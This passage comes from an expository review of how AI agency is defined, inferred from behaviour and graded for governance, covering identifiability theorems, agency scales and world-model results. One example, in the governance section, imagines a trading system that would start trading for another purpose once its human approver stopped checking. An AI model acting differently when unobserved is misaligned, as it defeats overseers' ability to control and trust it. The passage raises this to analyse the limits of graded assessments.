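A less secure part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the correct pair for a human being is considerably more complex than the three contrived ones. They point out that it would have to specify human biases in great detail. For example, experimenters have found that thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the pair would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

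These considerations show that the correct pair is complex, but it only has to be about as simple as the other pairs that produce the same behavior. Human behavior is complex too, and if people's motives and biases produce it, the shortest program for the behavior may well include them. But even if the conjecture is false, the contrived pairs are only slightly more complex, and the problem of opposite goals remains.

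Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has preferences, but their argument also bears on whether a system is an agent. The first of the three pairs, whose planner ignores its reward function, is what Orseau and colleagues call a device. This pair is always about as simple as the best goal-based description, which is consistent with the limit that the Solomonoff prior places on the odds of agency.

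### When we know the goal

Even if the observers agree that a system is an agent and know its goals, they may be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues determine exactly how much they can infer, assuming that the agent makes the best choices according to its own model of the world and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions where the observers saw it act.

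Take their medical AI again, with its new patients whose blood pressure a drug has fixed. For these patients, the AI's estimate of how much more often treatment 1 works than treatment 0 could be as low as

P₁(this blood pressure, success) + P₀(this blood pressure, failure) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities among old patients who received each treatment. In the example, these are 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimate could be as low as −0.4. The same calculation with the treatments exchanged shows that it could be as high as 0.8. The AI might therefore prefer either treatment.

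The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither probability can exceed the share of old patients who had this blood pressure, so the observer can rule out a treatment only if that share is more than half. Here it was 40 percent, so no pattern of successes and failures would have been enough.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of possible estimates, which supports the lesson of the moved cheese. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behavior rules out nothing if the observer knows only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different, and not how. The range also widens if the AI pursues something slightly different from what the observer measures. For example, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64 if the AI has its own concept of health and the observer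 knows only that at least 90 percent of the patients who recover by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's.

Some of an agent's beliefs are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that the people it makes decisions about would have done better in another group, such as another sex. Suppose benefits range from 0 to 1 and a decision gives people in one group an average benefit of 0.7. The AI may believe that the same people would have received anything from 0.7 less to 0.3 more in the other group. This range always includes zero and always has a width of 1, so by this definition of fairness, an observer can never conclude from such data that the AI means to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair.

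These theorems cover what behavior alone can show. Knowing how the system works can narrow the ranges. For the follower and the learner, looking at the program would be easier than running more trials.

### Is agency like velocity?

Perhaps agency depends on a frame of reference, as velocity does, and this is harmless as long as everyone states their frame. A passenger who walks forward at 2 meters per second in a train moving at 30 is moving at 2 meters per second relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground.

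This reply is partly right. Once an observer has specified the goals, the possible device rules and their prior probabilities, anyone can check the figure of 36/47, whatever Rajcic and Søgaard conclude about objective measurement.

But a frame is much harder to state for agency than for velocity. For the train, we only had to say "relative to the ground". For the follower, we had to list the goals, say what a device could respond to, give each hypothesis a prior probability and decide how often the cheese would move. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a precise mathematical definition of a frame for agency, so we can't easily tell when we have stated one completely.

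Velocities are also easy to convert. Someone who knows that the passenger is walking at 2 meters per second and the train is moving at 30 can work out the speed relative to the ground without further measurement. But nobody could work out the 0.74 in the third row of the table from the follower's 0.00003 in the first row. They would have to do a new calculation from the record. Jørgensen and colleagues provide a kind of conversion between a detailed causal graph and a coarser one, when every intervention in the coarser graph corresponds to one in the detailed graph. That conversion doesn't apply here, because wanting cheese isn't a coarser version of wanting to be near a light.

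Observers who disagree about whether a system is an agent can still make nearly the same predictions about what it will do next. After the 20 trials, the observer who considers only cheese goals classes the follower as a device and expects it to move toward the light on the next trial with probability 0.92. The observer who also considers light goals thinks the follower is probably an agent and expects the same move with probability 0.94.

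The difference in frames could matter a great deal if conditions changed. Suppose someone swaps the light follower's steering controls, so that steering left takes it right, and gives it time to detect the change. If the follower has the goal of being near the light, it will learn to steer the other way. If it only has a rule for which way to steer, it will keep ending up in the dark. Both observers can accept the result, whatever frame they started with. A difference in frames is therefore harmless when the two descriptions make the same predictions about everything we care about. When their predictions differ, we can often test which description is right.

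Stating the frame also doesn't prevent someone from choosing a convenient one. A developer who wanted to present the follower as a mere device could truthfully report the probability of 0.00003 and list every assumption behind it. Few readers would notice that considering one more pair of goals would have raised it to 0.74. This would be harder to do if developers chose the frame before seeing the results and reported the verdict under several reasonable frames. Readers would then see that the learner counts as an agent in all four rows of the table, while the verdict on the follower depends on which goals they think it might have.

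## Definitions that break agency into components

Another way to classify a system like the light follower is to list the properties that agents have and assess the system on each one. Many of these definitions come from work on AI governance. They contain little mathematics, but a developer can use them to see which part of a system to change.

### Four characteristics that increase agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and other systems. They name four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination. Each is a matter of degree:

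- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal that its operators or designers set, without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
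- Long-term planning is the degree to which its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the references and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself.

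The characteristics draw on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study people who delegate work to others. Someone who hires a lawyer to sell a house doesn't dictate each letter, and the lawyer deals with the buyer directly, perhaps for months.

Long-term planning is the oddest of the four components, because a system can score on it just by making long-range predictions. A climate model, for example, would score highly without pursuing any goal.

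### Four graded scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define levels from 0 to 5 for each of their four dimensions. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" in the table is whoever directs the system.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
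| 1 | Automates one task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
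| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All domains of human cognitive work |

Efficacy (E) combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it is. A system that can only observe gets E.0. For all others, the level equals an impact score plus an environment score, minus 1. Impact scores 1 if minor, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. The environment scores 1 if simulated, 2 if reachable only through people ("mediated") and 3 if physical. A program with complete control of a simulated world gets 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and a robot that can make only minor changes to the physical world gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the levels initial guidance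 and say that the weighting of the environments may need adjusting.

They rate four systems, including two language models that newer ones have long since replaced.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

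Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions, but neither Claude nor the Waymo car rates higher than the other on all four. Adding up the levels would put the car ahead, 14 to 13. Counting generality twice would produce a tie, and counting it three times would put Claude ahead.

### A minimum followed by a spectrum

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent proposes three requirements for any agent. The agent's actions must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe. It must pursue goals through several planned steps, and those goals must adapt to the environment. It must also keep some representation of its environment between interactions and update it.

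Systems that meet all three are then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, complexity of goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner rates as threshold for its interaction with the room and for its single cleaning goal. It rates as intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can return to its charger when the battery is low. It is weakest in learning because it can't improve with experience.

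Bent doesn't apply the minimum consistently. He places static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, below it partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn either. Bent may still be right to exclude expert systems, because they usually only give advice. The requirement that goals adapt is also hard to apply. Read literally, it would exclude AlphaGo, whose only goal is to win.

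### Pillars and functions

Another definition breaks agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence consists of knowledge, memory and the ability to reason with them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing and could just as well have had the opposite preference. A program that only estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, provided that its training rewarded only accuracy.

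Each pillar is a matter of degree, but a system that entirely lacks any one pillar isn't an agent. The definition comes with a separate claim that removing one pillar is enough to prevent most ways in which people could lose control of an AI system. The definition and this safety claim could each be right even if the other were wrong.

Agency can also be divided by function, into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and the capacity to plan. For example, someone making tea wants a cup of tea, has hands and legs to act with, knows where the kettle is, and works out that they should go downstairs and switch it on. An effective agent needs all four components in some form, but they need not all be in the same place.

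Under this division, every capacity except having goals could in principle exist without desires. A planner takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns an action, and somebody else can supply the goal. Google Maps, for example, plans a route to wherever its user wants to go but has no desire to go anywhere itself. Goals can also exist without the ability to plan. A publicly traded company has the goal of maximizing shareholder value, but as a legal entity it can't plan, so its board plans for it.

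### Required items and independent dimensions

These accounts have two different logical forms. Suppose each item i on a list gets a score xᵢ. If the items are jointly necessary, each has a threshold tᵢ, and a system is an agent only if

x₁ ≥ t₁ and x₂ ≥ t₂ and … and xₙ ≥ tₙ.

A profile is just the row of scores (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), with no thresholds.

The three pillars are jointly necessary, and so are Bent's minimum requirements. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a stricter list from enactivism, a school of thought that grounds agency in the organization of living things. An agent must create its own boundary instead of having an observer draw it, have norms that come from what it needs to keep existing, and actively regulate its exchanges with its environment. These conditions are also jointly sufficient, so anything that meets all of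 them is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros applied them to current language models and concluded that the models aren't agents.

Dung combines the two forms. Goal-directedness is necessary for agency, because a robot that moves entirely at random pursues nothing, however independently it moves. The other four dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). They are conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest.

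The difference matters for people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move only their eyes. Dung considers them agents who lack efficacy. Under the pillar definition, someone who couldn't even signal with their eyes would have no affordances and so wouldn't be an agent, whatever they wanted or planned.

Chan and colleagues' account could take either form, because they don't say how the characteristics combine. Suppose one system scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on the four characteristics, and another scores 0.5 on each. If agency is the sum of the scores, the first system has more, with 2.7 against 2.0. If agency is their product, the first has none and the second has about 0.06. The phrase "particularly in combination" suggests something closer to a product. The literature review example doesn't show which is right, because the more agentic system seems to score higher on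 several characteristics at once.

Chan and colleagues switch between treating agency as a scale and treating it as having necessary conditions. They write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but do not have agency, since the robots stay inside a factory and affect only what they are making. Yet a welding robot acts without a human in between and reliably achieves a measurable objective, so on a scale it should have at least a little agency. It has none only if agency requires something the robot lacks, such as underspecification.

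Setting a threshold on each dimension can turn an agency profile into a list of requirements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents in use, includes only systems that meet all of its agency criteria, which resemble the dimensions of a profile. For example, a system must be able to plan and carry out work together with its user, and it must make substantial changes to its environment through tools instead of only conversing.

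Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile also implicitly sets two necessary conditions for agency, because they write that an entity without a goal, or without any influence on its environment, is not an agent. Level 0 on either dimension therefore rules out agency, while the higher levels only indicate degree. They don't apply this strictly, since they call observation-only systems AI agents.

### How the accounts classify one chatbot

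ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, shows how much the form matters.

| Account | Result for ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 |
| Dung | Minimally goal-directed, but no autonomy or efficacy |
| Bent | Not an agent |
| *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | Excluded, because it only converses |
| Enactivist conditions | Not an agent |

The disagreement is partly about what the components mean. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the chatbot E.2 because its answers influence what people think and decide. Dung excludes this influence because he counts only effects that need no human in between. Dung also gives the chatbot no autonomy because it does nothing until someone types a prompt, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it level 2 because it produces answers independently once prompted.

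The rest of the disagreement comes from the logical form, because Bent lists conditions that an agent must meet, while a profile rates each component by degree. In a profile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and the same on generality, which is a modest difference. For Bent, adding tools may turn a language model into an agent, if the model really changes its environment, keeps track of its state and pursues goals. A regulator who used the list would then apply all the rules for agents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and none to ChatGPT-3.5, while one who used the profile might only tighten the rules a little.

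### Do the items overlap?

Chan and colleagues avoid the word "autonomy" because they think it mixes several concepts. The word corresponds mostly to directness of impact, one of their four characteristics, but overlaps with the other three.

Some components in these definitions overlap. The highest level of goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale includes interpreting vague objectives, which is close to underspecification, and generating one's own goals, which many people would call autonomy. One change to a system can also raise several scores. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, better reasoning may significantly increase both autonomy and goal complexity.

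Bent acknowledges such interactions and tries to define the dimensions so that they stay distinct. For instance, learning improves a system's future performance, while autonomy keeps it working when something goes wrong now. But keeping track of the environment appears twice, as a minimum requirement and as temporal coherence.

Overlap between components does little harm in a list of necessary conditions, because requiring the same thing twice excludes no additional systems. It matters more in a profile of scores, because adding up the scores counts the shared part twice, and it may be impossible to change one score while holding the others fixed.

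*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) illustrates the problem. To study how people judge an AI system's causal role in an outcome, the researchers varied the system's autonomy between scenarios and treated its efficacy, generality and goal complexity as unchanged. However, they defined autonomy partly as the ability to generate one's own goals, which also raises goal complexity on the scale they used, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. If people see a system that sets its own goals as more of a cause, we can't tell whether autonomy or goal complexity made the difference.

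### Goals without a test

All of these accounts except the enactivist one mention goals or preferences, but most provide no way to find out whether a system has any. Chan and colleagues refer to Dennett's account and to the formal criteria of Orseau and Kenton, but don't adopt either as a test. Bent requires goal-directed behavior "beyond simple pattern matching" without explaining how an evaluator would tell the difference.

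Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several measures of goal complexity, such as the length of the shortest description of a goal, or how long a person would take to do the tasks a system can complete. Using these measures requires already knowing what the goal is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo on goal complexity because it responds sensibly to complicated requests. This shows that users can give it complicated goals, but not that it has goals of its own, since a very capable planner without any could get the same rating.

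The pillar definition is more specific but covers too much. Suppose a medical program treats a missed tumor as twice as bad as a false alarm, so that it rarely misses one. By this definition, the program has a preference and therefore some goal-directedness. Most people would say that the doctors have the preference and the program is their tool.

Dung gives the clearest instructions. A system is minimally goal-directed if it keeps seeking or avoiding certain states in many kinds of situations, even when disturbed. At a higher level, it must choose actions by the value of their outcomes instead of by habit. Psychologists test this in animals by making an outcome less attractive. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and later the same food makes it ill somewhere else. The rat then gets the lever again, but pressing it produces no food. If the rat presses less than before, it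 was pressing for the food, and if it presses as often, it was acting from habit.

An evaluator could also use one of the formal criteria to fill in the item for goals. The list would then depend on that criterion's frame, including the choice of which goals to consider.

### Is it the system or its deployment?

Several items describe the circumstances in which people use a system more than the system itself. The autonomy levels, for example, depend on what the principal does. If a company removes a self-driving car's human supervisors, the car may move from A.4 toward A.5 without any change to its software.

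Efficacy depends by definition on the system's surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial AI that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Both could use the same underlying model. They add that efficacy rises steeply when a company builds a model into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Generality and goal complexity depend more on the system itself, though added memory can also raise goal complexity.

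Bent likewise concludes that two systems with similar designs may differ in whether they count as agents because of how developers implement and deploy them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions between fairly simple agents, people and their environment can give the whole system collective agency. Rating the parts separately could miss this collective agency.

A model that isn't an agent may become one as soon as a customer connects it to tools. Similarly, under the division by function, a planner without goals becomes part of an agent when its user supplies a goal and carries out the plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing systems regularly in each deployment, though they don't settle when a changed system counts as a different agent.

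### Why regulators might want grades anyway

Defenders of these accounts can reply that governance needs grades people can observe, and that a theoretically cleaner criterion is useless if nobody can apply it. For a language model that trades in real markets, an inspector can check whether a person approves each trade, but nobody can compute the model's MEG score against every goal it might have.

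Different grades also call for different rules, so a regulator needs more information than the label "agent" provides. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at autonomy level A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a human override. Efficacy helps determine how strict the safety requirements should be, and generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough. Goal complexity affects how hard a system is to check. Evaluators can compare a program's summaries with human-written ones, but long plans that balance competing aims are much harder to judge.

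Other proposals use different dimensions for the same purpose. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), for example, uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Fourie agrees that separating the dimensions is valuable for governance, but points out that a system's profile doesn't determine what type of agency it has. The system might, for example, be a legal agent but not a moral one.

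This defense overstates how observable the grades are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that choosing and validating a measure for each dimension remains a major task, and Bent assigned the example ratings by judgment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents a regularly updated collection of measures and benchmarks, organized around five characteristics nearly identical to Bent's. Software flags new publications, which researchers then review. The collection should make measures easier to find, but those measures may still disagree.

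The reply works best for autonomy and efficacy, where much of the evidence is in the system's permissions and the procedures of the company that runs it. It works much less well for goals. Two trading systems with the same abilities, tools and human approver would get the same grades, even if one would start trading for another purpose as soon as the approver stopped checking.

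## Whether agency comes apart or is one property

Accounts such as that of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's goals separately from its other properties. This assumes that agency comes apart into components, which could mean any of three things:

- We can define the components separately, so that explaining what a goal is doesn't require mentioning knowledge or skill.
- We can measure them separately, so that we can find out what a system wants without already knowing what it believes or how competent it is.
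- We can build them separately, so that a system can have one of them without the others.

None of these claims implies the next.

### Defining, measuring and building

Armstrong and Mindermann define a person's reward function and planner separately, but no behavior rules out any reward function, just as a rectangle's area alone doesn't determine its width or height. This could matter a great deal to an assistant that tries to help someone without knowing what they want. Whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall that any assistant could have under any reward function.

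We can sometimes measure two properties separately even though we can't build one without the other. A thermometer and a pressure gauge give separate readings for the air in a sealed tank, but heating that air also raises its pressure. Similarly, we could test how often a robot achieves its goals in a building and, separately, how much it knows about the building. But Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, a robot can't be good at achieving long and varied goals there without this knowledge.

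A programmer can also build components separately even when an observer can't measure them separately. For example, the programmer might put a goal in one file and a planning method in another. The program's behavior would still fit every reward function, but anyone who opened the files could see which reward function the programmer had written.

### What each criterion keeps apart

Dennett's intentional stance defines belief and desire separately, but an observer has to assign them together. On his definition, even an accurate weather simulator has no beliefs about the weather unless assuming that it wants something also helps predict its behavior.

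With extra information, an agent's goals and its model of the environment can be inferred separately. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, while another established method infers the goal from the policy and the model. Their own method infers the model from the policy and the goals. It normally recovers how the environment really works, but if we assume only that an agent acts consistently with its own model, it recovers that model instead, even if the model is wrong. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder could infer language models' beliefs partly because the prompts mostly supplied the desires.

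Orseau and colleagues' general method for telling agents from devices represents a system's utility function, its model of the environment and its error rate separately, but a change in one can compensate for a change in another when explaining the same behaviour. For example, a system trying to reach a balloon might have four possible moves at each of ten steps, make the best move nine times and walk into a dead end once. If it knows the map, it made one mistake, and its moves have a probability of 1/330. If its map leaves out the dead end, all ten moves may have been the best ones according to that map, in which case their probability is 1/11. The wrong map is therefore the better explanation if the observer initially considers it more than 1/30 as likely as the right one.

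The method then combines all such explanations into one probability that the system is an agent. The observer can still look at the probability of each goal. When the triangle switched between balloons, for example, the observer could soon tell that it had stopped heading for the magenta one, but for some time couldn't tell which of the others was its new goal.

Under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, decisions and utilities can't exist without each other, because the algorithm identifies one of each from every terminal edge. Their numbers can still differ. For example, a driver who wants to arrive early may choose both a route and a speed, which makes two decisions and one utility. The definition doesn't represent beliefs separately.

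Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, separates a system's utility function from its rationality parameter β, which describes how reliably the system pursues that utility. But β also reflects the system's abilities. For example, two mice might each find the cheese in 80 percent of trials. One always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is right only 80 percent of the time. The other has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way in a fifth of trials. Both mice have the same β (0.69) and the same MEG score (0.19).

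Everitt and colleagues' measure can tell these mice apart because it compares a system's performance with what its abilities allow. The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the other scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. To calculate these scores, the evaluator has to test each mouse's nose separately and already know that the goal is cheese.

### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

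The causal definition leaves out beliefs, but some systems must have something like them. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system that adapts well enough to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This model consists of a causal graph and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes, which is enough to predict the effect of any intervention.

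The theorem covers local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or swapping yes and no. If a system makes the best choice after every such intervention, mixtures included, its choices fully determine the causal model of everything that influences its utility.

The proof makes several assumptions:

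- The system's choice doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. Predicting the weather fits this assumption, but steering a car doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like steering.
- The best choice depends on how the environment behaves.
- The system knows which change has occurred. This makes adapting easier, so a system that has to discover the change for itself needs at least as much knowledge.
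- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For example, a variable might affect only how much the payoff varies and not its average, in which case it would leave no trace in the system's choices.

The proof works by finding the point at which the system changes its mind. Imagine a walker who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, without looking outside, and for whom it is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 50 percent. An experimenter who can control the weather makes it rain on a randomly chosen fraction λ of days, and tells the walker what λ is. If it would otherwise rain with probability r, the chance of rain is now

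λ + (1 − λ)r.

Suppose the walker starts taking the umbrella when λ passes 0.375. The chance of rain must then be 0.5, so r is (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. The experimenter repeats the procedure while holding the air pressure low, this time forcing some days to be dry, and finds that r is 0.8. When the experimenter instead holds down a barometer's needle, r is still 0.2. The experimenter can therefore learn from the walker's umbrella decisions that low pressure causes rain and that lowering the needle doesn't.

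Real systems make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider regret, which is how far a system's expected utility falls below the best possible. If regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows at most roughly in proportion to it, though the recovered graph may leave out weak causal links.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to adapt equally well.

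### Achieving many goals requires a world model

Richens and colleagues ask what a system must know to achieve many goals in a single environment. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They define an agent as a policy that takes a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it.

The theorem assumes that the agent's policy isn't random and that the agent can see the whole state of the environment. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them must not change over time. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals in a particular order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

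If P is the true probability of a transition, the policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.3, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 101 subgoals must encode the probability to within 0.07. With 1,001 subgoals, the allowed error falls to 0.02. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) must encode the probability to within 0.065 if it can handle 1,001 subgoals. An agent that can handle long goals therefore needs accurate knowledge even if it usually fails. But it may know little about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound with 101 subgoals and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

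In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. Before it starts, the robot commits to either "the door will open at most r times" or "more than r times", and it succeeds if it is right. The chance of more than r openings is 97 percent for r = 0, 85 percent for r = 1, 62 percent for r = 2 and 35 percent for r = 3, so the best robot switches to "at most r" at r = 3. It would switch there only if the probability of a push opening the door were between about 0.26 and 0.36, so an observer can roughly infer that probability from the robot's choices, and more pushes would narrow the range.

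This method can work even when the agent is bad at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need to know exact probabilities. To open a door with one action, a robot needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals doesn't determine any of these probabilities.

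Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the good regulator theorem from 1970 is just a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. This is a problem for a popular reading of the theorem, that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the earlier result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also proves that agents less general than the earlier result assumed still encode enough information to recover a world model.

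*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent perform well on average. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse side a fifth of the time wins with probability 0.68, 15 percent below the best possible 0.8. An agent that falls at most 15 percent short on this bet must therefore pick the better side at least 80 percent of the time, so its choices still show which side is better.

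Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory that distinguishes past events whenever they call for clearly different bets. However, good performance requires only the distinctions that the tasks test. If the tasks come in separate blocks, good performance favors an internal state with corresponding modules. Whether a system's knowledge divides into separate parts may therefore depend on its tasks.

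Achieving new goals and adapting to a changed environment also require different information. If air pressure and rain always change at the same moment, a system may be able to achieve any goal with information about how they change together. To adapt when someone intervenes on the pressure, it also needs information about which one causes the other.

### The dependence runs one way

The theorems show that a system needs a world model to achieve a broad range of goals, but nobody has proved that a system with a world model must have goals.

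Richens and Everitt prove that, given a causal model, we can work out the best policy for any utility function that depends on the model's variables. The same weather model is equally useful to a walker who wants to stay dry and to a photographer who wants to be caught in a storm, so we can't tell from the model alone which of these a system wants.

The agent in the 2025 theorem doesn't have a particular goal either. The theorem is about a kind of skill, namely how well the agent can achieve whatever goal someone gives it. A system could have a simple or short-term goal without having this skill or a world model.

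The theorem also leaves open whether an agent uses its world model to plan, because it shows only that the policy contains enough information for someone else to extract the model. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, so it would contain a world model in this sense even though, like Block's conversation machine, it only looked up its responses.

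### The case for one property

Someone who thinks that agency is indivisible could argue from three premises, each of which faces an objection.

1. *Beliefs and desires exist only through the way they guide action together.* A map that nobody consults isn't a belief, and a wish that could never affect what anyone does isn't a desire. The objection is that this may be true of the words "belief" and "desire" without being true of the things we care about. The weather simulator can predict a storm whether or not we call its prediction a belief.
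2. *We can identify what a system believes only together with what it wants.* This is true if we have only a record of behavior. But a developer may know what goal a system has received, and researchers can look inside it. Arghal and colleagues, for example, tried to decode a language model's map of a maze separately from its planned moves. And even if we could never identify two things separately, they might still be two things, like the width and height of the rectangle.
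3. *Broad success at achieving goals requires a world model, so a capable agent's components can't come apart.* The objection is that the theorems rule out only one combination, which is broad success without a model. They leave open whether a system could have an excellent model and no goals.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Anyone who accepts it should conclude that a system without desires has no beliefs. But even then, we might still be able to build a system that makes accurate predictions and has no desires.

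### The case for separate components

The opposite argument also has three premises.

1. *The same world model serves every goal, so having the model doesn't involve having any particular goal.* This follows from the theorem of Richens and Everitt. But their theorem is about the model as a mathematical object, and a real system acquires its model through some process, such as training. That process might also give the system goals, even though the model doesn't require them.
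2. *We can replace a system's goal and leave everything else the same.* The agents studied by Richens and colleagues work this way. However, being able to replace one goal with another doesn't show that a system can do without any. A die can land on any of its six faces, but it can't land on none of them.
3. *Some systems have one component without the others.* A weather simulator has a model without a goal, and an agent that pursues only the next step can do without a model. The objection is that what is possible for simple systems may be impossible for capable ones. The theorems provide an example, since an agent can do without a world model only until its goals become long and varied enough.

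These objections limit the conclusion but don't refute it. Whether agency is one property depends on which components are being compared. Broad skill requires knowledge of the environment, at least under the theorems' assumptions. Knowledge seems able to exist without goals, but it is uncertain whether this holds for very capable systems trained in particular ways.

### Is agency a natural kind?

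Another argument is that there is no deep answer to whether agency is one property or several, because agency isn't a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided up, not just what we find useful. Gold is a standard example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons. Weeds aren't a natural kind, because they are just plants that gardeners don't want.

One reason to doubt that agency is like gold is that people use the word for very different things. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions an argument that even memories can count as agents, and notes that some approaches in AI include thermostats. The paper itself adopts a much narrower definition, under which an agent must model the world, compare the consequences of its options and choose the one that best advances its goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add group agency, which some researchers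 attribute to ant colonies and corporate boards.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that once we know how a person's body, memories and character have changed over time, there is no further fact about whether this is still the same person. Similarly, once we know what information a system keeps, how it makes decisions and how it responds to changes, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent. The word "agent" would then be a summary of these features that works well for people, in whom they usually go together, but could mislead us about machines.

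This view also undermines the assumption that real agents are imperfect versions of an ideal utility maximizer. A common argument for that ideal is that anyone whose preferences don't fit a utility function can be exploited through a series of trades. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Lima against one in Oslo. They might swap the Lima job for the Oslo one, then go back to the Lima job at lower pay. But they can avoid this by accepting only offers that are better than their current job, without ranking the original two.

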